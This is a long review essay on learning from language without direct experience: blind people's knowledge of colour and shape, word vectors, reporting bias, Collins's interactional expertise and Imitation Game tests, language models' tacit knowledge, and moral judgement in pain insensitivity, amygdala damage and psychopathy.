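In the first letter, *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued that blind people might get their knowledge from patterns in how words are used, without reasoning about kinds. To show that these patterns exist, they used programs that do little besides distributional learning. Such a program gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, and adjusts the numbers as it goes through a large body of text so that they better predict which words occur near which. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. "Crow" and "pigeon" get similar vectors because both occur near words like "perched" and "nest", even if they seldom appear in the same sentence. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are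 at right angles.

Lewis and colleagues compared the similarities between the 30 animals' vectors with people's piles. The match was significant, although much weaker for colour than for shape. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2024) reports that the vectors predicted the blind group's colour piles but not the sighted group's. Lewis and colleagues also checked whether "skin", "scales", "fur" or "feathers" was closest to "shark" and to other animal names. The closest word was the right covering well above chance. For verbs such as "twinkle" and "flare", the similarities between vectors correlated at 0.63 with blind people's judgements and 0.59 with sighted people's, while the two groups' judgements correlated at about 0.90 with each other.

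The letter also raised the question of how blind people first learn which animals are related. The vectors contained that information too.

Kim, Elli and Bedny agreed in *Reply to Lewis et al* that language is probably a key source of knowledge about appearance, and said they had never meant to deny it. Their question was how people use it. They pointed out that on every feature, blind and sighted people were more like each other than either group was like the vectors. The vectors matched people reasonably well on shape but poorly on texture, whereas blind people did well on both. The vectors also led to mistakes that no participant made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish, which anyone who knows that a goldfish is a fish can rule out.

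Both letters seem right about what they directly tested. Lewis and colleagues showed that ordinary text contains a fair amount of information about appearance that simple statistics can extract. They didn't show that blind people extract it that way, and the feathered goldfish suggests that people do something more, or at least different. But that error came from one simple method, and a better distributional learner might not make it.

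Anceresi and colleagues offer some more direct evidence about people. They reanalysed an experiment that compared 21 people who had been blind from birth or before the age of three with 21 sighted people. Participants heard words and made-up words and decided as quickly as possible which were real. People generally recognise a word faster when many other words have similar vectors, and this effect was stronger in the blind group. That might mean blind people rely more on which words tend to appear together. However, the difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.047), and the task did not test knowledge of what things look like.

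### White elephants and reporting bias

The second letter, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, challenged the assumption about how people talk. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the study's 30 animals and counted the colours used to describe them. Only 25% of the colour descriptions gave the animal's usual colour, and for 23 of the 30 animals the most frequent colour was an unusual one, as in "white elephant". Someone who learned from these descriptions would have patchy and inconsistent ideas about animal colours, as the blind participants did. So the blind participants' results, which were supposed to count against learning from description, were compatible with it.

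The subtitles illustrate reporting bias, the tendency of speakers to mention what is unusual and leave the obvious unsaid. The term comes from *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, a 2013 paper by the computer scientists Gordon and Van Durme, who wanted computers to learn common knowledge from text and noticed that how often a word appears is a poor guide to how often the thing it describes occurs. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed". A program they used to extract facts found nearly a million indications that a person may have eyes and fewer than 1,600 that a person may have a spleen.

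Gordon and Van Durme trace this to cooperation between speakers. People try to tell each other informative and interesting things, so they leave out whatever the listener already knows or can work out. Nobody talks about "the man with two legs". What people mention depends on importance as well as rarity, so they pass over rare things that don't matter, such as a scratch on somebody's arm, and mention common things they care about. People also hardly ever state some facts, such as that you can't grab something out of reach, because everyone learns them early by moving around in the world.

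Experiments show the same tendency. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, had 43 Dutch students describe one of six objects on a screen so that a partner could pick it out. When the object was a tomato, it was the only one on the screen, so "the tomato" would have been enough. The less typical the object's colour was, the more often speakers mentioned it.

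When parents use adjectives with their children, they mostly describe features that things don't usually have. *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical* (Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky, 2020) found this in recordings of 64 children at home with their parents in the Chicago area, after asking other adults how common about 1,900 adjective-noun combinations were, such as "red onion". Parents mentioned typical features somewhat more to the youngest children, but even those children mostly heard about atypical ones. Speakers do give children some extra help, since *Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?* found that they add more unnecessary colour words for a child than for an adult. But parents of blind children don't seem to add descriptions beyond what sighted children hear. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Campbell,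 Righter and colleagues that found no systematic difference between the language the two groups hear.

Reporting bias limits what a learner can get by counting words. When Bergey and colleagues trained word vectors on the parents' speech, the vectors' similarities had practically no correlation with how typical a feature was (0.03). For vectors trained on Wikipedia, the correlation was only 0.25. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that much larger text-only models do better on typical colours.

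Reporting bias doesn't hide everything, because what people say often reveals what they take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", from which a careful listener can infer that dropped glasses usually break. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. Someone who hears about a white elephant and understands why people bother to mention colours can gather that elephants are usually some other colour, but not which one.

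In *Reply to Ostarek et al*, Kim, Elli and Bedny emphasised this sort of interpretation. They called the analysis of subtitles useful, but noted that many of the odd colours came from phrases such as the Pink Panther, the Red Lion Hotel and black sheep. Listeners understand that the hotel's name doesn't describe real lions. If blind people learned only the most frequent pairings, they would think that elephants are white. But when blind participants in the original study described their colour piles, they named an animal's usual colour more often than the leading unusual one. Their knowledge was patchy, but better than it would have been if they had relied only on how often words appear together.

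### What each side established

Ostarek and colleagues were right that the original argument had a gap. Kim and colleagues measured how easily people can describe colour and used this as a guide to what blind people hear, but the subtitles show that it is a poor guide. The low agreement on colour is therefore little evidence of whether blind people learn from descriptions.

There is still good evidence that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, because the best support was always the answers that hippos are furry and the odd answers about giraffes, which reporting bias doesn't explain. The second reply also makes it very unlikely that blind people just keep count of which words go together. But it raises a problem for the main claim it defends, because nobody can work out that a hippo is grey from knowing that it is a mammal. If blind people name the usual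 colours more often than the unusual ones, at least some of them must have heard those colours from somebody and remembered them.

The second objection in the letter by Ostarek and colleagues was that inference from kind relies on knowledge that must itself be learned. Before a blind person can infer that a crow has feathers, she must learn that crows are birds and that birds have feathers, and she probably learns both from what people say. They concluded that learning from description and inference depend on each other so closely that neither comes first. This seems right about how the knowledge begins, but the two needn't contribute equally to every judgement, and inference clearly contributed more to judgements about the texture of a hippo's skin.

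More recent work on language models makes the contrast between distributional learning and inference less sharp than both sides assumed in 2019. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight things with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree, so that close relatives shared more properties. They trained language models to predict the next word in text that included ordinary sentences stating these properties but never mentioned the tree. The text said that one of the things, a "bisder", had the extra property that it "chubbles bragely", but did not say this of its closest relative, the "ruper". After training, the models assigned a higher probability to a ruper chubbling bragely than to it having the extra properties of more distant relatives. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the sentences about shared properties.

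So a system trained only to predict words can learn to infer a thing's properties from its kind, and can learn the kinds themselves from which things people say the same things about. This partly explains where knowledge of kinds comes from. It also means that a learner that makes such inferences may have learned only from patterns in word use. The experiment gives no direct evidence about how blind people learn, and even models don't always show the effect. Larger models trained on the same text made fewer of these inferences, apparently because they could memorise the individual facts.

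### How many colours a fairy tale book has

The purpose of a man-made object is often a better clue to how it looks than its category. Hauptman and colleagues tested whether blind people use this clue when judging how many colours objects have. They compared 19 people born blind with 59 sighted people, 40 of whom formed the reference group. The study used 60 artefacts in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours served a purpose for one object and was useless or distracting for the other.

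Estimating the number of colours is a good test because people rarely say how many colours a thing has, so blind participants were unlikely to have memorised the answers. Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to objects for which colour is useful, and by about the same margin. A separate group of sighted people had rated how much having many colours would help each object serve its purpose. These ratings correlated with the estimates at 0.84 for sighted participants and 0.82 for blind ones. These correlations are high, but the raters had seen fairy tale books, and their memory of bright covers may have influenced their ratings.

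When the researchers asked for reasons, blind participants tended to cite the maker's intentions. One thought that an instruction manual would have a single colour so that people could find it among other booklets. Sighted participants also mentioned their memories of such objects.

A harder test is whether people agree on how much the two objects in each pair differ, such as how many more colours the fairy tale book has than the manual. Since the two objects have much the same shape, a person can't get this right just by knowing that books are colourful. The researchers put the same questions to a text-only version of GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI.

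| Whose differences within pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two groups of sighted people | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted people | 0.51 |
| Blind people and GPT-4 | 0.60 |
| Sighted people and GPT-4 | 0.23 (not significant) |

GPT-4 also gave more colours to objects for which colour variety is useful, and its estimates for all 60 objects correlated at about 0.5 with those of the average blind or sighted participant. So text contains much of the information needed to make these estimates. Some of GPT-4's answers were very different from anyone's, especially for scrapbooking tape, which it gave far more colours than people did.

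Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colour from language in partly different ways. This is more cautious than reading the table as evidence that the two share a way of estimating colours from language, which sighted people supplement by remembering what they have seen. Even the cautious conclusion may be too strong, because there were only 30 pairs. With so few, a correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5, and the last three rows may not really differ.

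GPT-4's explanations don't establish how it arrived at its estimates. It justified its answer about manuals by referring to "most I've seen", though it had never seen one. People's explanations are imperfect evidence too, since someone can make an estimate first and think of a reason afterwards. But the blind participants at least gave reasons that fit their estimates, and they could not have been remembering what the objects looked like.

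### A prediction about norms

None of these studies covered conduct, and their authors don't make the extrapolation that follows. If social knowledge works like knowledge of appearance, people should learn a norm well from language when it follows from a purpose, and badly when it is arbitrary or nobody remarks on it.

For example, somebody who knows what a library is for can work out that she shouldn't practise the trumpet there. Even if she had barely heard of birdwatching hides, once told that they are huts for watching wild birds at close range, she could work out that she should keep her voice down and not slam the door. But she would have to be told which side of an escalator to stand on, because that rule is arbitrary. Many arbitrary rules are still easy to learn, because signs and other people often state them. The hardest norms to learn should be those that are both arbitrary and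 unmentioned, such as how long to hold a handshake or how long a silence can last before it becomes awkward.

The studies also suggest that a learner who relied on inference would make the social equivalent of the furry hippo mistake, treating an unusual case as typical of its kind. She might know that a wake is a gathering for someone who has died, and keep a solemn face at one where everybody else was telling funny stories about the deceased. She might also misjudge a situation with conflicting purposes, such as an office party, where people are supposed to relax but also to keep their colleagues' respect.

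Reporting bias may distort what people learn about norms less than what they learn about colour. In Gordon and Van Durme's counts, "was late" is about fifteen times as common as "was on time". A program that took these counts at face value would conclude that people are nearly always late. But people usually mention lateness to complain or apologise, so a reader can infer that others expected them to be punctual. A reader can't similarly infer from a remark about a white elephant that elephants are normally grey. If this is right, people who learn from language should know most about the norms whose breaches others complain about, and least about those that people follow without noticing or whose breaches they are too polite to mention.

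## Can talking with insiders replace doing what they do?

People born blind overhear talk about sight, but they also spend their lives talking with sighted people, who answer their questions and notice their mistakes. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, think that enough conversation of this kind can teach a person to understand a practice as well as the people who do it, without teaching her to do it. They call this understanding interactional expertise. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) contrasts it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself. A sports coach who never played the sport has interactional expertise in it but not contributory expertise.

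Collins coined the term "interactional expertise" while studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. From the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences and talked physics with them over meals, although he could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already got the noise low enough, and that the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity they needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", an arrangement the big detectors would need. It had not. When Collins asked whether that arrangement could add new noise, Barish said "Of course", though he thought hard work would remove it. Collins invites readers of the transcript to guess what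 he asked before they reach it, to check how much his written explanation of the physics has taught them.

Reading the literature also doesn't teach an outsider whom to believe. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field, published a paper linking his early detections of gravitational waves, by then discredited, to bursts of gamma rays. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls asking physicists about the paper and finding that only he had read it. Weber's reputation had sunk so low that they ignored him. An outsider could not tell this from the paper itself, and in 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of the main online archive of physics papers.

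In their strong interactional hypothesis, Collins and Evans conjecture that someone with only interactional expertise could in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test involving language alone. The hypothesis applies to individuals, since a community in which nobody played tennis could not sustain the language of tennis. They also think this sort of understanding is common in everyday life. Men and women, for example, manage to live and work together although each group has experiences the other can only hear about.

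### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Whether talk can convey tacit knowledge depends on why the knowledge is tacit, and Collins distinguishes three cases. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realise that anyone needs to hear it. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of an early type of laser. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams naturally stood a heavy component on the bench, and their lasers failed because this made one wire too long. Those who spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the component upside down above the laser, often without knowing why it mattered. The explanation was published only later.

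Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Polanyi's cyclist, for example, has no time to follow instructions about angles and speeds. Collins doesn't see this kind of knowledge as an obstacle for machines, because a machine need not have those limits.

Collective tacit knowledge, the third kind, belongs to a social group, and individuals pick it up by taking part in the group's life. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute with a greeting. A soldier can repeat the same salute every time, but someone who greeted everybody exactly the same way would soon seem to be joking, hostile or mad. A good greeting depends on who the other person is, what has just happened and what people currently expect. Much of norm competence is knowledge of this kind, including knowing how loud is too loud in a lift.

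### How the Imitation Game works

To test for interactional expertise, Collins and Evans adapted the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes how their version worked with blind and sighted people. Three people sit apart and exchange typed messages. One is the judge, who makes up questions, usually six to eight, and sends them to the other two. One of these belongs to the judge's group and answers honestly, while the other pretends to belong to it. The judge then says who she thinks is pretending, how confident she is, and why.

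The researchers run the game in both directions and compare how often judges find the pretender. When the pretenders' group has talked a lot with the judges' group, as blind people have with sighted people, judges should do no better than guess. When the pretenders have had little such contact, as with sighted people pretending to be blind, judges should find them easily. The comparison helps rule out bluffing skill as the explanation, because if blind people succeeded only by bluffing well, sighted people should be able to bluff just as well.

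The first experiments, in 2004, involved colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison. According to Cardiff University's *Publications*, judges could not tell colour-blind people who pretended to have normal colour vision from people who had it, but they could identify people who pretended to have perfect pitch. The colour-blind people had heard talk of colour all their lives, while few of the people without perfect pitch had spent much time with anyone who had it. The comparison is a little unfair, because most colour-blind people see some colours.

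People who had been blind from a very early age were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. This surprised Collins and Evans, who had not really believed their own hypothesis and ran these games to find out where it failed.

Imitation games between men and women suggest that even a lifetime of contact with the other sex leaves gaps in understanding. In the late 1980s Collins tried and failed to show that women were better than men at spotting men who pretended to be women. Collins and Evans report that in a more refined version of the game, judges of both sexes spotted pretenders more often than they would by chance.

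### A sociologist among the physicists

Collins also took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and another physicist in the field and Collins each answered them. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which, and two chose Collins as the real physicist.

By 2015 he was attending only about one meeting a year and suspected that his expertise had faded, so he tried again with eight new questions. This time the markers gave each answer from 1 to 4 points, where 4 meant that the writer knew gravitational-wave physics. The highest possible total was 32 and the lowest was 8. Collins gives these average totals:

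| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew his work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

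The astronomers worked in the same department as some of the gravitational-wave physicists and had far more scientific training than Collins, but after years of conversation he beat them by a wide margin. The astronomer who did best said he had relied on seminars, papers he had read for committees, and magazine articles. Three astronomers are too few to settle much, but this is the closest any of these tests comes to comparing talk with reading.

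Collins gave himself the highest mark in the table, but when he looked into the low marks he had given the physicists, he found that some of the mistakes were his. One question asked why a future detector should go underground. He thought the main reason was to escape the changing gravitational pull of moving air, and he marked the physicists down for disagreeing. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more, and Collins had not been there to hear about it. If everyday norms change in the same way, someone who moves abroad for ten years may come home with slightly dated manners.

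### What passing shows

In the Imitation Game, unlike in most experiments, a small sample can make it easier for researchers to confirm their theory. The theory predicts that judges will do no better than chance, and with few games, judges who can do better may well appear not to. In *Who are you?* (2026), where players impersonated particular individuals, judges identified the right person in 17 of 30 games, or 57%. That is indistinguishable from guessing, but it is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 39% to 73%. Judges' confidence is not much help either, because those who chose wrongly were 72% confident on average.

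Collins's first test has the same weakness. Only two of his nine judges made a choice, and there was a one in four chance that both would have picked him by guessing. His strongest evidence is that the other seven specialists couldn't decide, but they were comparing him with a single physicist on seven questions.

The choice of questions matters too. Collins and Evans say that the test banned mathematics and avoided personal questions, such as who had supervised Collins's doctorate. They also edited the answers to remove stylistic giveaways. These rules make sense if the aim is to test understanding of the physics, but they mean Collins passed as a physicist only on the subjects he could talk about.

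Judges also need to know the subject, because passing as an expert among people who don't know it is weak evidence of expertise. In the 2015 test, the two social scientists unfamiliar with Collins's work gave every group between 17 and 20 points, so they could not tell experts from non-experts.

Arsal and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the game. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and to say their thoughts aloud, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Seven of the blind speakers had been blind from birth, though five of the eight could at least see a hand moving. Then 221 judges read the 32 transcripts one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The table gives the judges' sensitivity, a score that is 0 for guessing. An unbiased judge with a score of 0.44 would be right about 59% of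 the time, and one with a score of 0.94 would be right about 68% of the time.

| Judges | Sighted people pretending to be blind | Blind people pretending to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 (no better than chance) |
| 39 sighted specialists who train blind people to get around | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The first column broadly fits the theory, since blind judges caught sighted pretenders most easily. Length may have helped them, because genuine blind accounts averaged 338 words and the imitations 184, but sighted judges had the same clue and did worse. The specialists had worked in the field for 13 years on average, but their results did not differ statistically significantly from those of other sighted people.

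The second column, however, counts against the strong hypothesis. The researchers wrongly predicted that sighted judges would be unable to spot blind people pretending to be sighted. The judges could not ask follow-up questions, which should have made pretending easier. A lifetime of talking with sighted people therefore seems to bring blind people close to describing a street crossing as a sighted person would, but not all the way. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that people rarely discuss how they cross the road, so blind people have had little chance to learn it from conversation.

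None of these tests measures skill, and Collins and Evans don't claim they do. They hold that conversation teaches people to understand a practice but never how to do it. The two are fairly easy to tell apart in physics, but harder in social life, where people apologise, console and tease mostly by talking. Even so, a player in a typed game has time to think and doesn't face a crying friend, so someone could give excellent answers about how to comfort a widow and still freeze when he meets one at a funeral.

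### The objection from embodiment

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s on that computers could not be intelligent without bodies, because people understand the world by moving and acting in it. Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, replied by citing the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth, yet Sacks described her as completely fluent.

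Collins sided with Lenat about individuals and with Dreyfus about groups. He agreed that a community of lions would have no concept of a chair like ours, because lions' legs don't bend the right way for sitting on one. But he thinks a lion cub that could talk and grew up among people would learn to recognise chairs and discuss them as we do, "in spite of its funny legs", because it would only need to live among creatures that sit.

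Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, objected that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back. Selinger also argued that the body matters when people first acquire language, and challenged Collins to explain how something with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins answers that even if a learner needs a body, Madeleine's case suggests a minimal one is enough. This seems a good defence of the claim about people, but it is a weaker defence of the claim about machines, as Collins has since partly conceded. Madeleine had a human brain, which evolved in a species with human bodies, and a computer has no such inheritance.

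The evidence for learning from talk alone is thinner than the argument suggests. Collins and Evans admit that Sacks is not a reliable source here, since he was writing for another purpose. They also now think their strong hypothesis needs modifying, because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops. Collins himself spent years around the physicists' laboratories, and seeing the equipment may have helped him. Rodrigo Ribeiro studied three interpreters who helped a Japanese steel company pass its methods to a Brazilian one over more than 30 years. They learned to talk about steel-making while standing next to it, and Ribeiro thinks this made learning easier. Collins and Evans reply that people who get close to the work also hear more of the talk. That is true, but it means neither side has separated the effect of being near the work from the effect of hearing more talk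 about it.

### Why Collins doubts that machines can join in

Collins holds that an individual can understand a practice without doing it and with hardly any body, which suggests that language models might too. Yet he has long argued that machines cannot acquire collective tacit knowledge. In his 2007 article "Bicycling on the Moon", he claimed that human brains have special access to what a society knows, and that no known or foreseeable machine shares this access.

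Collins has since softened his position. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he credits recent systems with startling improvements in handling language and with the potential to keep up as human knowledge changes. His article with the computer scientist Simon Thorne focuses mostly on language models' lack of access to scientists' conversations. Scientists work out what to take seriously largely by talking within small groups whose members trust each other, but language models learn mainly from writing. When physicists silently agreed to ignore Weber's paper, for example, they left little text for a model to learn from.

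Collins and Thorne tested 20 models in April 2025 with a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers to swap the contestant's box for the remaining one. Swapping doubles the chance of winning the car. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended swapping. All ten people who answered the same problem raised the possibility that a survivor might prefer the goat.

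The contrast is striking, but the comparison was not quite even. The researchers explained the original puzzle to the human participants before asking about the apocalypse, so the participants probably wondered why the apocalypse had been added. The researchers also discarded four of the 14 human replies, two for giving no reasons and two for getting stuck on the original puzzle.

Also, the models probably had the relevant social knowledge, since people have written plenty about food being worth more than cars when society collapses. Collins and Thorne themselves describe "overshadowing", in which a famous puzzle dominates a model's answer and the model ignores a changed detail. One model, asked about a dead cat placed in a box with a radioactive isotope, gave it a 50% chance of being alive. If that happened with the goats, the models resemble the blind people who knew the colours of fruit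 but did not use that knowledge when judging similarity.

Collins and Thorne expect later models to get the goats right, but only because people will have written about the problem by then. They explain an earlier improvement the same way. In 2023 ChatGPT failed to recognize that glass doors would spoil the game, and it later succeeded, presumably after people had discussed the example online or someone had corrected it by hand. But this explanation can account for almost any success after the fact. It also fits badly with another of their tests, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this perfectly, although probably nobody had discussed it before, and Collins and Thorne admit that this puzzles them. Their claim that models fail whenever a question is new is therefore too strong.

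A related classification, *More problems of large language models* (2026), divides models' failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where the models get their information. By contrast, the philosopher Céline Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, but she uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state helps to cause all the behaviour that fits the rule. A model could meet that condition without belonging to any society, so Budding and Collins could both be right.

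Collins and Thorne accept that models may soon learn from speech as well as writing, and they imagine placing one in a community of physicists, as Collins once placed himself. They think it would need general training in physics before exposure to the specialist gossip. They also worry about models absorbing speech from everywhere, with no expert group to decide what counts. These practical obstacles are much easier to overcome than a lack of the right kind of brain.

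Access is also less of a problem for everyday manners than for physics, because people often complain in writing when others break the rules. If Collins is right about access, a model trained on text should have the most trouble with norms that a family or office has worked out among its own members, and with new norms that people have only begun to talk about.

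## What happens to social knowledge when feeling or early language is missing?

Collins learned to talk like a physicist after decades of ordinary social life. People born blind have that background too, since they feel fear and guilt, get told off, and talk with their families from infancy. People who lack one of these things can help show how much social knowledge depends on it. Some have language but lack a feeling that matters to morality, such as pain. Others had very little language for years, though they grew up among people who looked after them.

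### Judging a pain one has never felt

A few people are born unable to feel pain. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, studied whether 12 such patients could tell how much something hurts somebody else. Neurocritic (2006), in *Misery and Empathy*, explains that the patients had an inherited fault in the thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals. They did not grimace or pull away when the researchers pricked them, pinched them or applied 50°C heat. Because the fault is in the nerves, the patients lack the feeling of pain without any known brain damage.

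The patients first rated from 1 to 10 how painful various situations would be for other people, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite. Their ratings didn't differ from those of people who feel pain. They were also about as likely as anyone else to see pain in a facial expression. Then they watched clips of accidents, such as a boxer badly spraining an ankle and a gymnast falling from a bar. The clips left out the victims' faces and cries. The patients rated the pain in them lower than people who feel pain did, their ratings varied more, and they found the clips less upsetting.

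Everybody hears that having a tooth drilled hurts, and a viewer can see from a grimace that something is wrong. But in the clips, a viewer has to notice how the gymnast lands and work out what that did to her. The patients may therefore resemble Connolly's blind participants, who knew the colours of fruit but didn't use that knowledge unprompted. Another explanation is that the patients' own experience was misleading. They had presumably fallen many times without pain, whereas a blind person has no comparable false impression of red.

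Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, but the comparison group showed no such link. Emotional empathy may therefore partly make up for never having felt pain. The study had only 12 patients, so it could easily have missed moderate differences on the tasks where it found none.

A later brain-imaging study by Danziger's team compared 13 patients who cannot feel pain with 13 other people. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that watching injuries and pained faces activated two regions associated with pain, the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, in both groups. Many researchers had taken this activity as a sign that observers simulate another person's pain with their own pain circuits, but these patients could hardly do that. The team suggested that the regions respond to how upsetting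 the scene is. The same regions are active during grief and social exclusion, so the patients may have understood physical pain partly through their own emotional pain.

Pain sensitivity also seems to matter in the general population. *People with psychopathic traits feel less pain* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a Dutch study in which people less sensitive to electric shocks tended to underestimate how much pain others felt.

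An even more extreme case is a 43-year-old American woman whom researchers call Kim (not the psychologist Judy Kim). She was born without touch, pain, or any sense of temperature, pressure or where her limbs are. *The unembodied metaphor* (2023) tested whether she understands idioms based on touch. For example, participants had to choose "drove a hard bargain" to describe a woman who talked down the price of a car by five thousand dollars. Kim got 29 of the 30 touch idioms right, while her friends and family averaged 28.3.

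This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly everyone who paid attention scored close to the maximum, and a person can learn what driving a hard bargain means without thinking about hardness. Kim can also learn about hardness in other ways, such as from the sound an object makes when it strikes a surface. Her social life is more relevant. *Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* reports that she recognises emotions in herself and others and gets on normally with a variety of people. The paper's explanation is that she could take in her parents' affection by watching and listening to them. Even a single case like hers is enough to show that normal social development doesn't strictly require touch.

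In *Bilateral amygdala damage linked to impaired ability to predict others' fear* (2021), Cardinale, Reber and colleagues studied people with damage to both amygdalae, brain structures involved in responding to threats. These patients were worse than other people at predicting from written descriptions when someone would feel afraid, though not at predicting other emotions. But their judgements about whether it is acceptable to frighten someone were normal.

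People who had never felt pain could judge it from a written description, but people with damage to the amygdala, which is involved in fear, could not judge fear this way. Perhaps others talk more about what hurts than about what frightens, particularly to a child who can't feel pain and has to learn not to burn herself. Or the amygdala may do more than produce the feeling of fear, in which case the damage also affected the patients' concept of it. Either way, these patients could apparently know that frightening people is wrong and still fail to foresee that a particular act would frighten someone, which could lead to plenty of unkindness in everyday life.

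### Psychopathy and moral rules

Psychopathy is the best-known supposed example of people who know the rules but lack the feelings behind them. The term covers traits such as superficial charm, dishonesty, impulsiveness and lack of guilt. In prisons, assessors usually measure it with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which has 20 items, each scored from 0 to 2. The violence inhibition model is a common explanation of how these traits lead to wrongdoing. *Law, Responsibility, and the Brain* explains that, in this model, a sad or frightened face normally holds people back from violence. A child who didn't respond to other people's distress would miss the signal from which most children learn why hitting is worse than talking in class.

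In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair tested this idea with Turiel's questions about whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Unlike the other prisoners he tested, psychopathic prisoners did not distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Surprisingly, they tended to treat all the rules as moral, saying that even breaking a convention would be wrong with permission. Blair thought they were trying to seem reformed. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, notes that the results could equally mean that psychopaths regard every rule as moral.

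In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a list of transgressions and told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules. The prisoners had to choose which half, which removed the incentive to condemn everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

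That conclusion is reasonable, but Levy raises a good objection to the stronger claim that their moral knowledge is intact. He says the prisoners had to judge which acts most people would call wrong regardless of the rules, whereas Blair had asked participants for their own opinions. An anthropologist can learn to predict which acts a community condemns without condemning them herself. Levy adds that telling the prisoners that half the acts belonged in each category made the task easier, and that those with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy still did worse.

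*Beyond Trolleyology* reports a more direct comparison, in which some American online workers said whether they personally found the actions in a set of moral dilemmas acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's standards, so neither side of the dispute is completely right.

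Psychopathy is only weakly related to moral judgment. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas where someone must harm one person to save several, and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning, as measured by the reasons people find important. Each correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people on that measure. If the correlation on Aharoni's task is about as weak, a study of 109 prisoners would miss it more often than not.

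Sacrificial dilemmas are also a strange way to test for a missing moral sense, because many philosophers would defend the "unusual" choice of saving more lives. Marshall and colleagues describe a study by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) in which psychopathic offenders answered such dilemmas much as other people did. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care enough to act on it. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* replies that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can get right by reasoning from what they know about words and rules. The paper argues that the deficit appears in judgments about whether it is all right to cause somebody distress.

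Age may matter as well. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes research in which young offenders with psychopathic traits differed from their peers in more areas of morality than adults with such traits do. Perhaps the adults had eventually learned what the young offenders had not, or had only become better at giving the expected answers. Testing only their moral verdicts can't show which explanation is right.

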